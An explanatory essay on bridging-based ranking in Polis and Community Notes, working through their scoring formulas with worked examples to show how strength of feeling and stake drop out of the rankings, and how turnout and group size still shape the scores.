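# Why bridging-based ranking ignores how strongly raters care

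## What is bridging-based ranking, and what does it mean to care strongly?

Bridging-based ranking orders items, such as social media posts, policy proposals or fact-checking notes, so that those approved by people who usually disagree with each other come first. The two best-known systems are Polis, an online consultation tool in which participants vote on one another's short statements, and Community Notes, the feature of X (formerly Twitter) through which volunteers write and rate notes that add context to posts. Polis participants can agree, disagree or pass, while Community Notes volunteers can rate a note helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful. Neither system lets raters, the people whose votes determine the ranking, record how much they care about the matter.

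### Engagement-based ranking and the alternative

The case for bridging starts from a complaint about how social media feeds rank posts. A platform holds far more posts than anyone could read, so software chooses a few for each user. Most large platforms rely largely on engagement-based ranking, which predicts which posts the user is most likely to click, share, comment on or keep watching, and places those highest. Ovadya (2022), in *Bridging-Based Ranking*, a report for Harvard's Belfer Center, argues that this creates a harmful loop. People attend to threats and outrage whether or not the material is true, so the ranking gives that material more attention, which brings money, status and power. Anyone who wants those things, including politicians and journalists, then has a reason to produce more of it, while sober reporting gets less attention.

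Ovadya worries more about what people produce than about what they see. Even a small change in a platform's goal can affect what people produce. When YouTube changed its main goal from video views to watch time in 2012, it gave creators a reason to make longer videos, though both goals measure engagement.

The early steps in this argument seem reasonably well supported. Ovadya cites studies in which moral-emotional language and attacks on the other side raised engagement. The last step, from feeds to a more divided society, is less certain. Ovadya acknowledges that researchers disagree about how much recommendation systems foment division, and assumes that the choice of ranking makes some difference. In *Bridging Systems*, Ovadya and Thorburn (2023) likewise say that hostility between political parties has grown alongside digital communication, and that researchers still dispute whether one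 caused the other.

Ovadya argues that two popular remedies would leave the incentive in place. A chronological feed rewards whoever posts most. Letting users pick their own ranking gives them more control, but does little to reduce what a politician gains from a divisive post. Ovadya's alternative changes what earns attention. If one article about immigration is likely to set the two sides further against each other and another is likely to help them understand each other, an engagement ranking would probably favour the first, because it keeps people arguing on the site, while a bridging ranking would favour the second.

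Ovadya and Thorburn say the aim is to increase "mutual understanding and trust across divides", which should make room for productive conflict, deliberation or cooperation. They do not want to end conflict or draw everyone towards a homogeneous centre. They also do not want platforms simply to show people more posts from the other side, since some research suggests that this can make relations worse.

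That aim concerns what happens to people after they read something, which a feed can't observe directly. Working systems therefore use a stand-in that Ovadya and Thorburn call diverse approval: an item counts as bridging if people who would normally disagree both approve it. Konya, Thorburn and colleagues (2025), in *Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground*, trace the first implementation to YourView, an Australian policy forum, in 2012. Polis and Community Notes came to the idea independently. The team used bridging methods with more than 100 Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders, and one of these methods is about as simple as the idea gets. For each statement $s$, find the share $a(s,G)$ of each group $G$ that agrees, and take the lowest share as the score:

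$$a_{\min}(s) = \min_{G}\, a(s,G)$$

Suppose 90 per cent of group A and 30 per cent of group B approve of one proposal, while 60 per cent of each group approve of another. If the groups are the same size, the proposals tie in a plain count, with 60 per cent support each. The minimum rule scores a proposal by its lowest approval rate in either group, so the first gets 0.3 and the second gets 0.6. Polis multiplies the groups' approval rates instead, and Community Notes fits a statistical model to separate a note's general appeal from its appeal to one side.

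Although these formulas differ, Blair, de Raaij and colleagues (2026), in *The Structure of Bridging*, identify two properties behind the intuition. An item bridges more if more people approve it, and also if its approvers disagree more about other items. Software can calculate both from votes without interpreting the text. Ovadya considers this an advantage, because people in many of the regions where recommendation systems do the most harm speak languages that software handles badly.

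### Orientation, intensity and stake

People in very different positions can all vote "agree". Suppose a town with no late bus asks residents to vote on the statement "The town should run a bus at 11 p.m."

Suppose four people vote on a proposal for a late bus. A hospital cleaner on the evening shift gets a lift home from a colleague who is about to retire. Without the bus she will have to give up her job, but she hasn't thought that far ahead, and she taps "agree" and moves on. A retired man who campaigns for public transport also agrees. He will never ride the bus, but he has written to the local paper about it twice. A student with a car agrees because buses seem like a good thing on the whole. A woman who lives beside the terminus disagrees furiously because the engines would wake her every night.

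| Resident | Orientation | Intensity | Stake | Recorded vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cleaner | for | low | high | agree |
| Campaigner | for | high | low | agree |
| Student | for | low | low | agree |
| Neighbour | against | high | high | disagree |

Orientation is whether a person favors an item, opposes it or does neither. Intensity is how much the person cares about the item, whichever way they lean. Stake is how much the result would affect the person's life or interests, whether or not they feel strongly.

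The first two definitions follow *Who cares?* (Cavaillé, Chen and Van der Straeten, 2024), a study of how surveys can identify the people who care about an issue. It represents person $i$'s preference on a proposed reform $k$ as a number $u_{ik}$ between −1 and 1. The sign gives the orientation and the absolute value, $|u_{ik}|$, gives the intensity. The cleaner might be at +0.2 and the campaigner at +0.9, but a ballot that keeps only the sign records the same vote for both. The closer the number is to 1, the more likely the person is to make sacrifices to support the reform, and the closer it is to −1, the more likely they are to make sacrifices to oppose it. Somebody with no time or money to spare may therefore seem to care less than they do.

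*Who Cares?*, an earlier working paper by the same team (Cavaillé, Chen and Van der Straeten, 2022), instead put orientation and intensity on separate scales. Orientation ran from −1 (full disagreement) to 1 (full agreement), and intensity ran from 0 to 1. This allows for a person who is torn about an issue but cares about it a great deal. On Polis such a person would probably pass, and so might somebody with no interest in the question.

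Stake is not part of either definition. The team treated it separately, as whether a policy would affect a respondent personally, and checked how well different survey methods detected it. Answers on an ordinary favour-or-oppose scale revealed little about who stood to benefit. When respondents had to spend a limited budget of credits across ten issues, their votes helped distinguish likely beneficiaries from people the policy would not affect. So stake and intensity tend to go together, which is some reason to think that intensity provides useful information, though the tendency still allows many exceptions like the cleaner.

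### The objection

The objection is that bridging-based ranking counts two people equally if they vote the same way, even when one is mildly pleased and the other's livelihood depends on the result.

This describes the method correctly. In the framework of Blair and colleagues, voters differ only in which items they approve. If the cleaner, the campaigner and the student also vote alike on everything else, no formula based on those votes can distinguish them. Polis leaves out strength of feeling deliberately, at least in the sense that somebody chose the format. *Votes*, a documentation page from the Computational Democracy Project, the nonprofit behind Polis, describes the three-way record of agree, disagree and pass as intentional and specifically tailored to the algorithms.

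Survey data suggest why the omission might matter. In a 2022 working paper, Cavaillé and colleagues found that large majorities of both Republicans and Democrats supported fiscal discipline on the ordinary scale, but the credit budget showed that Republicans cared about it more. A bridging ranking that used only the direction of those opinions would class fiscal discipline as common ground between the parties, which in one sense it is, but would not show that Democrats might trade it away sooner.

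But the short form of the objection combines two complaints, one about intensity, or how strongly people feel ("mildly pleased"), and one about stake, or what they stand to lose (a livelihood). If the town asked its residents how strongly they felt and weighted their votes accordingly, the campaigner would gain influence and the cleaner would lose some. Anyone who raises the objection on behalf of people like the cleaner therefore needs a way to measure stake instead. That is probably harder, since the cleaner herself hasn't yet worked out what she stands to lose.

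Bridging was a reaction against engagement-based ranking, which does respond somewhat to strength of feeling. A furious reader comments, shares and comes back, and the software counts each of those acts. This is a poor measure, because fury at a headline is not the same as caring about a policy. But a ranking built on one vote per person drops the signal altogether.

Parts of the objection have been published, mostly by people who design or study bridging systems. Blair and colleagues come closest to raising the part about intensity. They acknowledge that their measures combine ideological distance, strategic voting and the salience of an issue (how much it matters to people) into a single signal of disagreement. They attribute this to their use of approval votes, the main signal that platforms such as Polis have, and do not argue that it makes the rankings worse.

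Other authors have also raised the concern that bridging-based ranking could reward bland content. Ovadya ends the 2022 report with a warning that platforms may also need rankings that promote critical information over content that is "bridge-building but frivolous". Ovadya and Thorburn list as an open problem the possibility that rewarding diverse approval could encourage shallow material such as cat memes. They point out that promoting puppy videos might produce more cross-party approval while doing nothing for political discussion. Blair and colleagues suggest rating comments for substance and giving platitudes less weight. In their method, each comment splits the voters into approvers and disapprovers, and the score of any other comment depends on how well it does on both sides of that split. The proposed weights apply to the splits, so a platitude would matter less when the formula scores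 other comments but could still score well itself.

In *Bridging in Social Media Feeds Censors Controversial Topics*, Milli, Thorburn and colleagues tested a related worry on 70 million links shared on Facebook. A naive version of bridging could improve the quality of the top-ranked sites but also push down links about controversial topics.

The most direct criticism came from Austin Clyde, then a visiting research fellow at the Harvard Kennedy School, in response to an early draft of Ovadya's proposal. In *Algorithmic Systems Designed to Reduce Polarization Could Hurt Democracy, Not Help It* (2022), Clyde warned that a system tuned too hard for bridging could soften public debate and silence some views, and asked whether climate advocates should tone down bad news. Ovadya conceded that heavy-handed bridging might stifle the democratic process or hamper activism, and called for research on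 how to tell constructive conflict from destructive conflict. Clyde's argument, however, is about dissent, and it applies equally to lukewarm and passionate dissenters.

None of these works combines the two claims to argue that bridging rankings favour bland items *because* raters can't record how much they care. Polis and Community Notes do not collect intensity, as anyone can confirm by looking at their voting buttons. The claim that their rankings therefore favour bland items is a prediction about results, and it could still be false. There is already some evidence against the version in which bland means vague. *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text* (Dong, Thorburn and colleagues, 2026) used language models to score how ambiguous the statements in four Polis consultations were, and found no significant link between ambiguity and support from both of the opinion groups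 Polis had identified among the voters. But an item can also be bland without being vague, as a kitten video is.

The prediction could also come true for reasons unrelated to intensity. If two groups lean in opposite directions on abortion, the minimum rule will give any firm statement about it a low score, whether the people in those groups care deeply about the issue or barely think about it. Asking them how much they care would not, on its own, make either side approve.

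## How does Polis score a statement, and where does strength of feeling drop out?

Polis loses strength of feeling when a participant votes by pressing one of three buttons, because it records only +1, 0 or −1. All later scoring is arithmetic on those values. The arithmetic still matters to the objection because it gives some votes more influence than others, for reasons unrelated to how much participants care.

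### From votes to opinion groups

Participants in a Polis consultation see and vote on statements one at a time. The statements, which the software calls comments, answer an open question from the organisers. The software builds a table with a row for each participant and a column for each statement, and enters +1 for agree, −1 for disagree and 0 for pass (Small, Bjorkegren and colleagues, *Polis*, 2021). In the column for the late bus, the cleaner, the campaigner and the student each get +1 and the neighbour gets −1.

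Many cells in the vote table stay empty, because few people vote on every statement. Polis fills each gap with the average vote on that statement. If 60 people agree with the late bus, 30 disagree and 10 pass, the average is +0.3, so everyone who hasn't voted on it gets +0.3. This number is only a placeholder, though it looks like a mild preference. Polis uses it to find the groups, but leaves it out when it computes the score.

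Polis also drops anyone who has voted on fewer than seven statements, because such people would clump together in the middle of the results. Small and colleagues call the number "somewhat arbitrary". In a Taiwanese consultation about Uber, 1,238 of nearly 2,000 participants remained after this cut and the removal of some statements. The cut excludes people who vote only on the one matter they care about and then leave. Those who care enough to stay can cast hundreds of votes and write new statements, but they still get only one vote on each statement.

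Polis then uses principal components analysis, a standard way to summarise a large table in a few numbers. It finds the line along which participants' votes vary most, defined by a weighted combination of statements, and gives each participant a position on it. Then it finds a second line, at right angles to the first, that captures the most remaining variation. The two positions place each participant on a flat map, where people who vote alike tend to be close together.

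How much a statement shapes this map depends on how evenly it divides people and on how many other statements divide them the same way. Suppose a town splits into the same two camps over ten statements about the colour of its buses, and splits quite differently over one statement about closing the hospital. The main line of the map will follow the split over bus colours, and the opinion groups probably will too, even if nobody cares much about the buses. But people may write more statements about the things that matter to them. Blair and colleagues, whose own method also depends on which statements people submit, expect contentious issues to attract more statements and moderators to remove irrelevant ones. If so, the number of statements about an issue partly reflects its importance, though a few prolific writers could produce the same effect.

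Two people who cast the same votes on the same statements land on the same spot on the map, however strongly each of them feels, so distance from the centre doesn't measure conviction. It mostly reflects how consistently someone's votes follow the main splits. The placeholders for missing votes pull people with few votes towards the centre, so Polis corrects for this by multiplying each person's distance by $\sqrt{C/C_p}$, where $C$ is the number of statements and $C_p$ is the number that the person has voted on. Somebody who has voted on 25 of 100 statements moves to twice the original distance.

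Finally, Polis divides the map into opinion groups using the k-means algorithm. K-means starts with a chosen number of centres, assigns each participant to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average position of its participants, and repeats until little changes. To save computing time, Polis first merges participants into as many as 100 small clusters and then groups those. Polis tries two, three, four and five groups and picks the number that gives the tightest and best-separated groups. Early in a consultation, the best number can change every few votes, so Polis switches only when a new number has been best four times in a row.

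### From groups to a score

Polis can now compute the group-informed consensus of a statement $s$. For each opinion group $g$, let $A_g(s)$ be the number of members who agreed with the statement and $N_g(s)$ the number who voted on it. The score is the product of the groups' estimated approval rates:

$$C(s)=\prod_{g}\frac{1+A_g(s)}{2+N_g(s)}$$

The added 1 and 2 keep the estimate sensible when there are few votes. The Computational Democracy Project's *Group Informed Consensus* explains that they prevent division by zero and set the rate to one half for a group with no votes. With hundreds of votes, they make almost no difference.

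Nothing in the formula refers to disagreement. A vote that is not an "agree" appears only in the total, and the total includes passes. Polis's code confirms this: it finds the number of passes by subtracting the agrees and disagrees from the total. So a pass lowers the score exactly as much as a furious objection does. Take a group of 20 in which 15 people agree:

| The other five members | Estimated approval rate |
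|---|---|
| disagree furiously | 16/22 = 0.73 |
| disagree mildly | 16/22 = 0.73 |
| pass | 16/22 = 0.73 |
| do not vote on the statement | 16/17 = 0.94 |

The score therefore loses some of the direction of people's views as well as their intensity, since it treats a "pass" like a vote against. Somebody with no interest in late buses who presses "pass" lowers the proposal's score as much as a neighbour who votes against it because the buses would keep them awake every night. If the uninterested person had closed the page instead, the score would not have changed.

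Passes and disagreements do differ elsewhere in Polis. They have different values in the vote table, so they can place a person in different groups. They also affect how often other people see the statement. Polis chooses the next statement for each participant at random, but gives more weight to some than to others:

$$\text{weight}(s)=\Big[P_{\text{agree}}\,(1-P_{\text{pass}})\,(1+E)\,\big(1+2^{\,3-N/5}\big)\Big]^2$$

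Here $P_{\text{agree}}$ and $P_{\text{pass}}$ are the estimated shares of all voters who agree and pass, $N$ is the number of votes so far, and $E$ measures how much the statement helps to place people on the map. The last factor favours new statements by starting at 9 and falling towards 1 as votes come in. If 15 people agree and five pass, the statement's weight is about 58 per cent of what it would be if the five had disagreed, assuming the same $E$.

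The Computational Democracy Project's *Comment Routing* explains that frequent passes suggest unclear phrasing, irrelevance or lack of focus. It adds that the team is still debating whether people also pass on expert opinions because of their technical language. If they do, a statement that matters a great deal to the few who understand it will score badly and reach fewer people.

### Unequal influence and the small-group veto

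The formula ignores intensity, but some votes affect the score more than others. Suppose an opinion group of 70 and another of 30 have all voted on a statement, and 60 per cent of each approve. The score is (43/72) × (19/32), or about 0.355. If one member of the large group switches to "agree", the score rises to 0.363. If one member of the small group switches instead, it rises to 0.373, a gain about 2.3 times as large. Without the small correction terms, the ratio between the two gains is 70/30.

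A lukewarm member of the small group can therefore move the score more than twice as far as a devoted member of the large one. The Computational Democracy Project intends something like this, since it designed the measure to counter the "tyranny of the majority", and a plain count of votes would let the 70 outvote the 30 every time. But everyone in the small group gets the same extra influence, however much or little they care.

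Blair and colleagues point out that, for a fixed number of supporters, the product of the rates is highest when the groups contribute equal numbers of supporters, or as near to that as their sizes allow. With the same groups of 70 and 30, a statement with 60 supporters might seem to bridge the groups best when 60 per cent of each support it, which means 42 people and 18. Ignoring the correction terms, its score is then 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36. With 30 supporters in each group, the score rises to (30/70) × 1, or about 0.43, even though most of the large group does not approve.

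Because the score is a product, one group can also block a statement. With groups of 90 and 10, suppose everyone in the large group agrees with a statement and everyone in the small group disagrees. The score is (91/92) × (1/12), or 0.08. A second statement, which 63 people in the large group and seven in the small one agree with, scores 0.46. It ranks far higher even though it has 70 per cent support overall and the first has 90 per cent. The makers of Polis want this too. They expect high scores to go to statements with 70 to 80 per cent support in every group, rather than to whatever a couple of large groups want.

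Such a veto seems easiest to defend when the ten have strong feelings and the 90 have weak ones. But the score is still 0.08 when the ten are mildly irritated and the 90 are desperate, or when all ten pass. If none of the ten votes, their factor goes back to one half and the score rises to 0.49, which is higher than the score of the statement that seven of them approve.

### The importance mark

Polis's makers chose the coarse votes deliberately, but the mathematics does not require them. Principal components analysis and k-means also work on fractions, so the vote table could hold +0.2 for the cleaner and +0.9 for the campaigner. Only the score would need a new rule, because it counts the people who agree, and fractional votes can't be counted that way.

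Small and colleagues acknowledge that Polis tends to do less well when people have to rank or prioritise options, such as colours for a bike shed. They consider another tool, All Our Ideas, better at producing an overall order. It shows people two ideas at a time and has them choose the one they prefer, so it can separate ideas that almost everyone likes but that people would rank differently. In Polis, almost everyone would vote "agree" on all of those ideas, which would end up with similar scores.

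The 2021 paper also proposed a remedy to explore in future work, which was to let participants mark a statement "This comment is important to me" in addition to agreeing or disagreeing. The team expected to take these marks into account when choosing which statements to show people. The paper does not say whether the marks would also change the group-informed consensus.

Polis's score still does not account for strength of feeling. The project's description of the score uses only the number of agrees and the total number of votes, and the code calculates it from the same two counts. The documentation of votes doesn't mention a way to mark a statement as important. Some version of the software may offer one as an option, but using it would not change this score. The code does contain a quantity called importance, which helps determine which statement to show next. Polis calculates it from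 agreement, passes and position on the map, not from participants saying that a statement matters to them.

### Other formulas for the same votes

Other formulas could replace the product, and the choice changes the ranking a good deal. None of the formulas in Blair and colleagues' paper would account for intensity, because they all take approval votes as input.

The minimum rule, which scores a statement by its lowest approval rate in any group, comes from Remesh, the platform that Konya and colleagues used for their peacebuilding dialogues. Remesh usually groups participants by what they say about themselves, such as nationality or age, rather than by their votes. Participants vote on a sample of the statements, and software predicts the rest of their votes before the approval rates are calculated.

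Under this rule, an extra approval raises a statement's score only if it comes from the group with the lowest approval rate. If 60 per cent of a group of 70 and 50 per cent of a group of 30 approve, the statement scores 0.5. Another supporter in the large group adds nothing to the score, however badly that person wants the statement to succeed, while another in the small group adds one thirtieth. The rule also becomes more sensitive to error as the number of groups grows. Konya and colleagues worried that a single wrong prediction about one age or religious group could exclude a statement that bridged the main divide, so they added a second set of statements selected with the Community Notes algorithm.

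Remesh also has participants vote between two statements. These votes show which statement a person prefers but not by how much, and the minimum rule ranks statements by the share of people who agree.

Blair and colleagues' main complaint about both platforms is that they rely on one fixed set of groups. In their alternative, every statement $y$ splits the voters in turn, and the score of another statement $x$ is its average result over all $m$ splits:

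$$B(x)=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{y} b\big(a_{x|y},\,a_{x|\bar y};\,w_y\big)$$

In this formula, $a_{x|y}$ is the share of $y$'s approvers who also approve $x$, $a_{x|\bar y}$ is the share of everyone else who approve $x$, and $w_y$ is the proportion of voters who approve $y$. The function $b$ turns $a_{x|y}$ and $a_{x|\bar y}$ into a score for that split.

The team proved that any bridging score must have this form if it meets three conditions. The score for a combined set of statements must be the average of the scores for its parts, weighted by their size. The result must also stay the same when voters swap identities, and when every voter is copied the same number of times. Blair and colleagues connect the identity condition with the principle of one person, one vote. A formula could still meet that condition while giving more weight to every strongly felt vote, whoever cast it, because the condition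 only stops a formula from favouring particular people.

One choice for $b$, called pairwise disagreement, stays close to the Polis product but takes the size of each side into account:

$$b=4\,w_y(1-w_y)\,a_{x|y}\,a_{x|\bar y}$$

For each pair of people who approve $x$, we find the fraction of statements on which the two vote differently. The score is the sum of these fractions. Two approvers who differ on eight of ten statements add 0.8 to the sum, while two who differ on one add 0.1.

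The formula leaves out both how much the two people want $x$ and how much their disagreements matter to them. If they differ only on whether to close the hospital, they contribute 0.1, even if they have not spoken to each other since the subject came up. Two friends who differ on eight statements about bus colours contribute eight times as much.

Another choice for $b$ is the *p*-mean, a family of averages with an adjustable setting $p$:

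$$b=\big(w_y\,a_{x|y}^{\,p}+(1-w_y)\,a_{x|\bar y}^{\,p}\big)^{1/p}$$

At $p = 1$ this is the ordinary approval rate. As $p$ falls, the lower of the two rates counts for more, until at minus infinity only the lower one counts, as on Remesh. (At $p = 0$ the formula becomes a geometric mean.) With two sides of equal size, a proposal approved by 90 per cent of one and 30 per cent of the other compares as follows with one approved by 60 per cent of both:

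| Setting | 90% and 30% | 60% and 60% |
|---|---|---|
| $p = 1$ | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| $p = 0$ | 0.52 | 0.60 |
| $p = -1$ | 0.45 | 0.60 |
| $p = -\infty$ | 0.30 | 0.60 |

Blair and colleagues interpret this family in terms of welfare. In their reading, each side's utility is the share of its members who approve, and the formula combines the two utilities. This leaves out strength of feeling, so a side in which 60 per cent are mildly pleased receives the same utility as one in which 60 per cent are overjoyed.

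### How much depends on the grouping

Blair and colleagues tried the formulas on ballots from the 2007 French presidential election, in which 2,836 voters had marked which of 12 candidates they approved. Of these voters, 47 per cent approved of the centrist François Bayrou. Pairwise disagreement and the *p*-mean, with *p* set to minus infinity, both ranked him first. The Polis score put the far-left candidate Arlette Laguiller first and Bayrou 11th, although he had more approvers and they disagreed more with one another than hers did.

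The votes were identical in each case. Blair and colleagues blame the way the Polis method had divided the voters. A product falls sharply if even one group contains few of a candidate's supporters, so a candidate with broad support can still score low, depending on where the group boundaries fall. The Computational Democracy Project also warns, more mildly, that the score can vary significantly with the opinion groups.

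This is one election, and a ballot with 12 candidates differs from a consultation with dozens of statements. On ballots from 2002, with 16 candidates, Jean-Pierre Chevènement came first under both the Polis score and the *p*-mean, while Lionel Jospin, who had more approvers but a less varied set of them, came first under pairwise disagreement. Still, the 2007 result is a reason to be cautious about blaming a strange Polis ranking on the lack of intensity, because the grouping alone can move a candidate from one end of the list to the other.

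The team also deleted votes from the French ballots to test how reliable each ranking was with missing data. The Polis ranking became noticeably less reliable when fewer than half the votes remained. In a simulation of how Polis chooses what to show people, it even tended to reverse the full-data ranking at low rates of voting. The other two formulas remained reliable. Blair and colleagues suspect that the clustering causes the problem, and note that participants in a typical Polis dataset have cast only about 15 per cent of the possible votes.

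That comparison probably understates how well Polis performs. The test kept the rule that drops people with fewer than seven votes. At 15 per cent, a voter in a 12-candidate election has fewer than two votes on average, so almost nobody would be left to form groups. The paper also examines a Seattle minimum-wage consultation with 54 statements. At the same rate, participants there would have about eight votes each, so many more of them would remain.

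## How does Community Notes score a note, and does it matter who bothers to rate?

Community Notes avoids the trouble that clustering causes Polis, because it never sorts raters into groups. It places each rater on a continuous line of disagreement, then estimates how much of a note's support raters' positions on that line fail to explain. The formula has no term for how strongly raters feel. But volunteers on X choose which notes to rate, and they are probably more likely to rate when they care, so strength of feeling may still affect the score somewhat through who rates. The model cancels most of this effect when a whole camp rates in large numbers, but much less of it when only the camp's keenest members rate.

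### What a rating records

Suppose a post on X claims that the late bus would cost each household £500 a year, and a volunteer adds a note linking to the council's estimate of £5. The campaigner rates the note helpful within a minute. The student also rates it helpful because the source is clear. The neighbour rates it not helpful because anything that helps the bus's chances makes her angry. The cleaner is at work and never sees the note.

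The software stores these ratings as 1 for helpful, 0.5 for somewhat helpful and 0 for not helpful. The current model uses all three values, according to *Gaming Consensus* (Selvam, Baxter and colleagues, 2026), a joint study by Stanford researchers and staff who run Community Notes. Of the 126.9 million ratings in the study, 59.7 per cent were helpful, 37.2 per cent not helpful and only 3.1 per cent somewhat helpful. People often describe the ratings as simply yes or no, which was nearly true of the original system, then called Birdwatch. *Birdwatch* (Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues, 2022) describes a table of zeros, ones and gaps, although volunteers had already given some "somewhat helpful" ratings.

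The middle value, 0.5, is a judgment of the note, not a measure of how strongly the rater feels about the subject. Someone who has campaigned for buses for years might give the note 0.5 because they find it accurate but badly worded, while a passer-by with no interest in buses who finds it clear would give it 1.

An extreme rating also doesn't reveal much about the person who gave it. Selvam and colleagues show that, with everything else fixed, the change in a note's score is linear in the value of a new rating, so anyone who wants to move the score as far as possible should choose 0 or 1. That gives people with strong feelings a reason to avoid the middle. But nearly 97 per cent of all ratings are 0 or 1, and most of those can't come from people with unusually strong feelings.

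Volunteers can also tick reasons for their rating, and X uses some of these in separate checks. If many raters tick "incorrect" when the software would not expect them to, the note needs a higher score before X shows it. But a reason like this only describes what is wrong with the note. It doesn't measure how much the rater cares about the subject.

### From ratings to a score

The model predicts the rating that rater $u$ will give note $n$ by adding four terms:

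$$\hat r_{un}=\mu+i_u+i_n+f_u f_n$$

The first term, $\mu$, is an average level for all ratings. The rater intercept, $i_u$, measures leniency and is high for people who rate most notes helpful. The note intercept, $i_n$, is the support that the other terms leave unexplained, and Community Notes uses it as the score. The last term multiplies the rater's viewpoint factor by the note's. It is positive when the rater and the note are on the same side of the main line of disagreement and negative when they are on opposite sides.

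For example, a note might have an intercept of 0.3 and a factor of 0.6, with the average level at 0.2. For a rater of ordinary leniency with a factor of +0.5, the prediction is 0.2 + 0 + 0.3 + (0.6 × 0.5), or 0.8. For an equally lenient rater with a factor of −0.5, it is 0.2. The note's intercept adds 0.3 to both predictions, and the difference between them comes from the raters' viewpoints.

Nobody tells the software where raters or notes stand. It starts with the ratings and searches for the set of numbers that minimises

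$$\sum_{(u,n)}\Big[e_{un}^2+\lambda_f\,(f_n^2+f_u^2)+\lambda_i\,(\mu^2+i_n^2+i_u^2)\Big]$$

where $e_{un}$ is the gap between a rating and the model's prediction of it, and the sum runs over all the ratings that people have actually given. The first part is the squared error of each prediction. The rest is a penalty on large numbers, which stops the model from reading too much into a handful of ratings. In 2022 the penalty on the intercepts, $\lambda_i$, was 0.15 and the penalty on the factors, $\lambda_f$, was 0.03. Wojcik and colleagues chose the five-to-one ratio so that the model would explain as much as possible by viewpoint before it gave a note any credit of its own.

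To see what the ratio does, suppose that everyone who rates a note has a viewpoint factor of +1 and gives it a 1, and that the average level and the rater intercepts are zero. The note's intercept and factor then have to add up to about 1, but the ratings don't determine how to divide that total, so the division depends on the penalties. The total penalty is smallest when the intercept gets 1/6 and the factor gets 5/6, so the note scores about 0.17. With equal penalties, it would score 0.5.

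X shows a note to the public only if its intercept exceeds a threshold, typically 0.40 according to Selvam and colleagues, the same as in 2022. Notes with intercepts below a second threshold, −0.08 in the original system and −0.05 in the newer study, get the label "not helpful". Notes between the two thresholds need more ratings.

The model represents disagreement along a single dimension. In the early data, adding a second dimension reduced the typical prediction error only from 0.076 to 0.073. Selvam and colleagues add that extra dimensions might lead the system to bridge differences in taste, such as whether people like jokes in notes. They say the single dimension usually corresponds to political orientation in practice. The model does not separately account for disputes that cut across this dimension, however bitter they are.

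As on the Polis map, a rater's distance from the middle of the line isn't a measure of passion either.

### Equal weights, with two complications

Once the model has values for everything except a note's intercept, the intercept follows from simple arithmetic. Goyal, Arora and Goel (2026), in *Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes*, write the step out. First subtract from each rating the parts that the average level, the rater's leniency and viewpoint explain:

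$$d_{un}=r_{un}-\mu-i_u-f_u f_n$$

Then add up what is left and divide by the number of ratings, $N_n$, plus a penalty term $\lambda$:

$$i_n=\frac{\sum_u d_{un}}{N_n+\lambda}$$

The sum counts each rater once, with the same weight. If the campaigner and the student have the same leniency and viewpoint, their ratings of the bus note have exactly the same effect. Goyal and colleagues object to the equal weights for a different reason. Because some raters judge quality better than others, they propose weighting raters by how well their ratings track quality.

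Subtracting leniency makes rare praise lift a note more than routine praise, which resembles measuring intensity, but the correction measures how strict raters are across all the notes they rate. If two people with the same viewpoint have rater intercepts of +0.3 and −0.3, and both rate a note helpful, the harsh rater's adjusted rating is 0.6 higher. A strict rater with no interest in the bus gets the same correction as an equally strict rater who depends on it. If either of them changes a rating from 0 to 1, the sum rises by 1.

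The penalty term makes the number of ratings matter too. X scales it by the average number of ratings per note in the whole dataset, so it does not grow when a particular note gets many ratings. It acts like a fixed number of imaginary ratings with an adjusted value of zero. If that number is ten, a note with ten real ratings whose adjusted values average 0.6 scores 6/20, or 0.3. With 40 real ratings and the same average, it scores 24/50, or 0.48, and crosses the threshold. If people rate more when they care more, notes on topics that many people care about have an advantage over equally good notes on topics that few do.

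The equal weights hold only while the note's viewpoint factor stays fixed. In the full procedure, a new rating can also change the factor, and Goyal and colleagues point out that fitting the factor and the note's score together adds a term that links them. This link matters a good deal for how turnout affects the score.

### Turnout between camps and within them

With the raters' numbers held constant, finding a note's two numbers means fitting a straight line to points on a graph. Each rater is a point, with viewpoint on the horizontal axis and rating on the vertical axis. The line's slope is the note's viewpoint factor, and its height where viewpoint is zero is the note intercept.

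In a simplified case with no penalties, the average level and the rater intercepts are zero, and every rater has a viewpoint factor of either +1 or −1. Sixteen people at +1 rate a note 1, and four at −1 rate it 0. The plain average is 0.8, but the note intercept is 0.5, because the line runs from 0 at the left to 1 at the right and the intercept is its height in the middle. With only two viewpoints, the note intercept is always halfway between the two camps' averages, however many people each camp contains.

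| + side | − side | Plain average | Note intercept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 give 1 | 4 give 0 | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| 32 give 1 | 4 give 0 | 0.89 | 0.50 |
| 16 give 1 | 2 give 1, 2 give 0 | 0.90 | 0.75 |
| 8 give 1, 8 give 0 | 2 give 1, 2 give 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 16 give 0.5 | 4 give 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

(These scores are not comparable with X's threshold of 0.40, because the toy case leaves out the average level and the penalties.)

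If the eager side doubles its turnout, as in the second row, the score doesn't change. With penalties, it changes only slightly. With a total penalty weight of 3 on the note intercept and 0.6 on the note factor, which keeps the five-to-one ratio, doubling the eager side raises the score from 0.42 to 0.43. A side that turns out in large numbers because it cares more therefore gains almost nothing from the extra raters, provided they all rate the note the same way.

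In the third row, two of the four opponents like the note, which raises the score to 0.75. The score is the same whether or not those two are typical of the − side. Perhaps half of that side would approve of the note, or perhaps 95 per cent would reject it and the few who like it were unusually keen to rate it.

The effect can also run the other way. Suppose 100 people on the − side see the bus note. Ninety think it is fair enough and would rate it helpful if pressed, but they scroll past. The other ten are furious, and all of them give it 0. The − side's average is then 0, so the note scores 0.5 if everyone on the + side likes it. If all 100 had rated it, the − side's average would have been 0.9 and the score 0.95. Turnout therefore works as a crude measure of intensity within each side, because people who care enough to rate get a weight of one and the rest get zero.

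The last two rows show what the score leaves out even when people do rate. A note that splits each camp in half gets the same score as one that everybody finds somewhat helpful, and as one that one camp loves and the other rejects. They tie because total approval is the same in each case once the effect of viewpoint is removed.

The toy case also shows how far the full procedure departs from equal weights. The note again starts with 16 ratings of 1 and four of 0. If its viewpoint factor is held at 0.5, one opponent switching to 1 raises the score by 0.05, and one supporter switching to 0 lowers it by the same amount. If the factor can change too, the opponent's switch raises the score by 0.125, while the supporter's lowers it by only 0.031. A rater from the side with the lower turnout has four times as much influence because there are a quarter as many of them. This resembles the extra influence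 that Polis gives members of small opinion groups, except that here a side may be small because most of its members didn't care enough to rate, leaving the few who did to represent them all.

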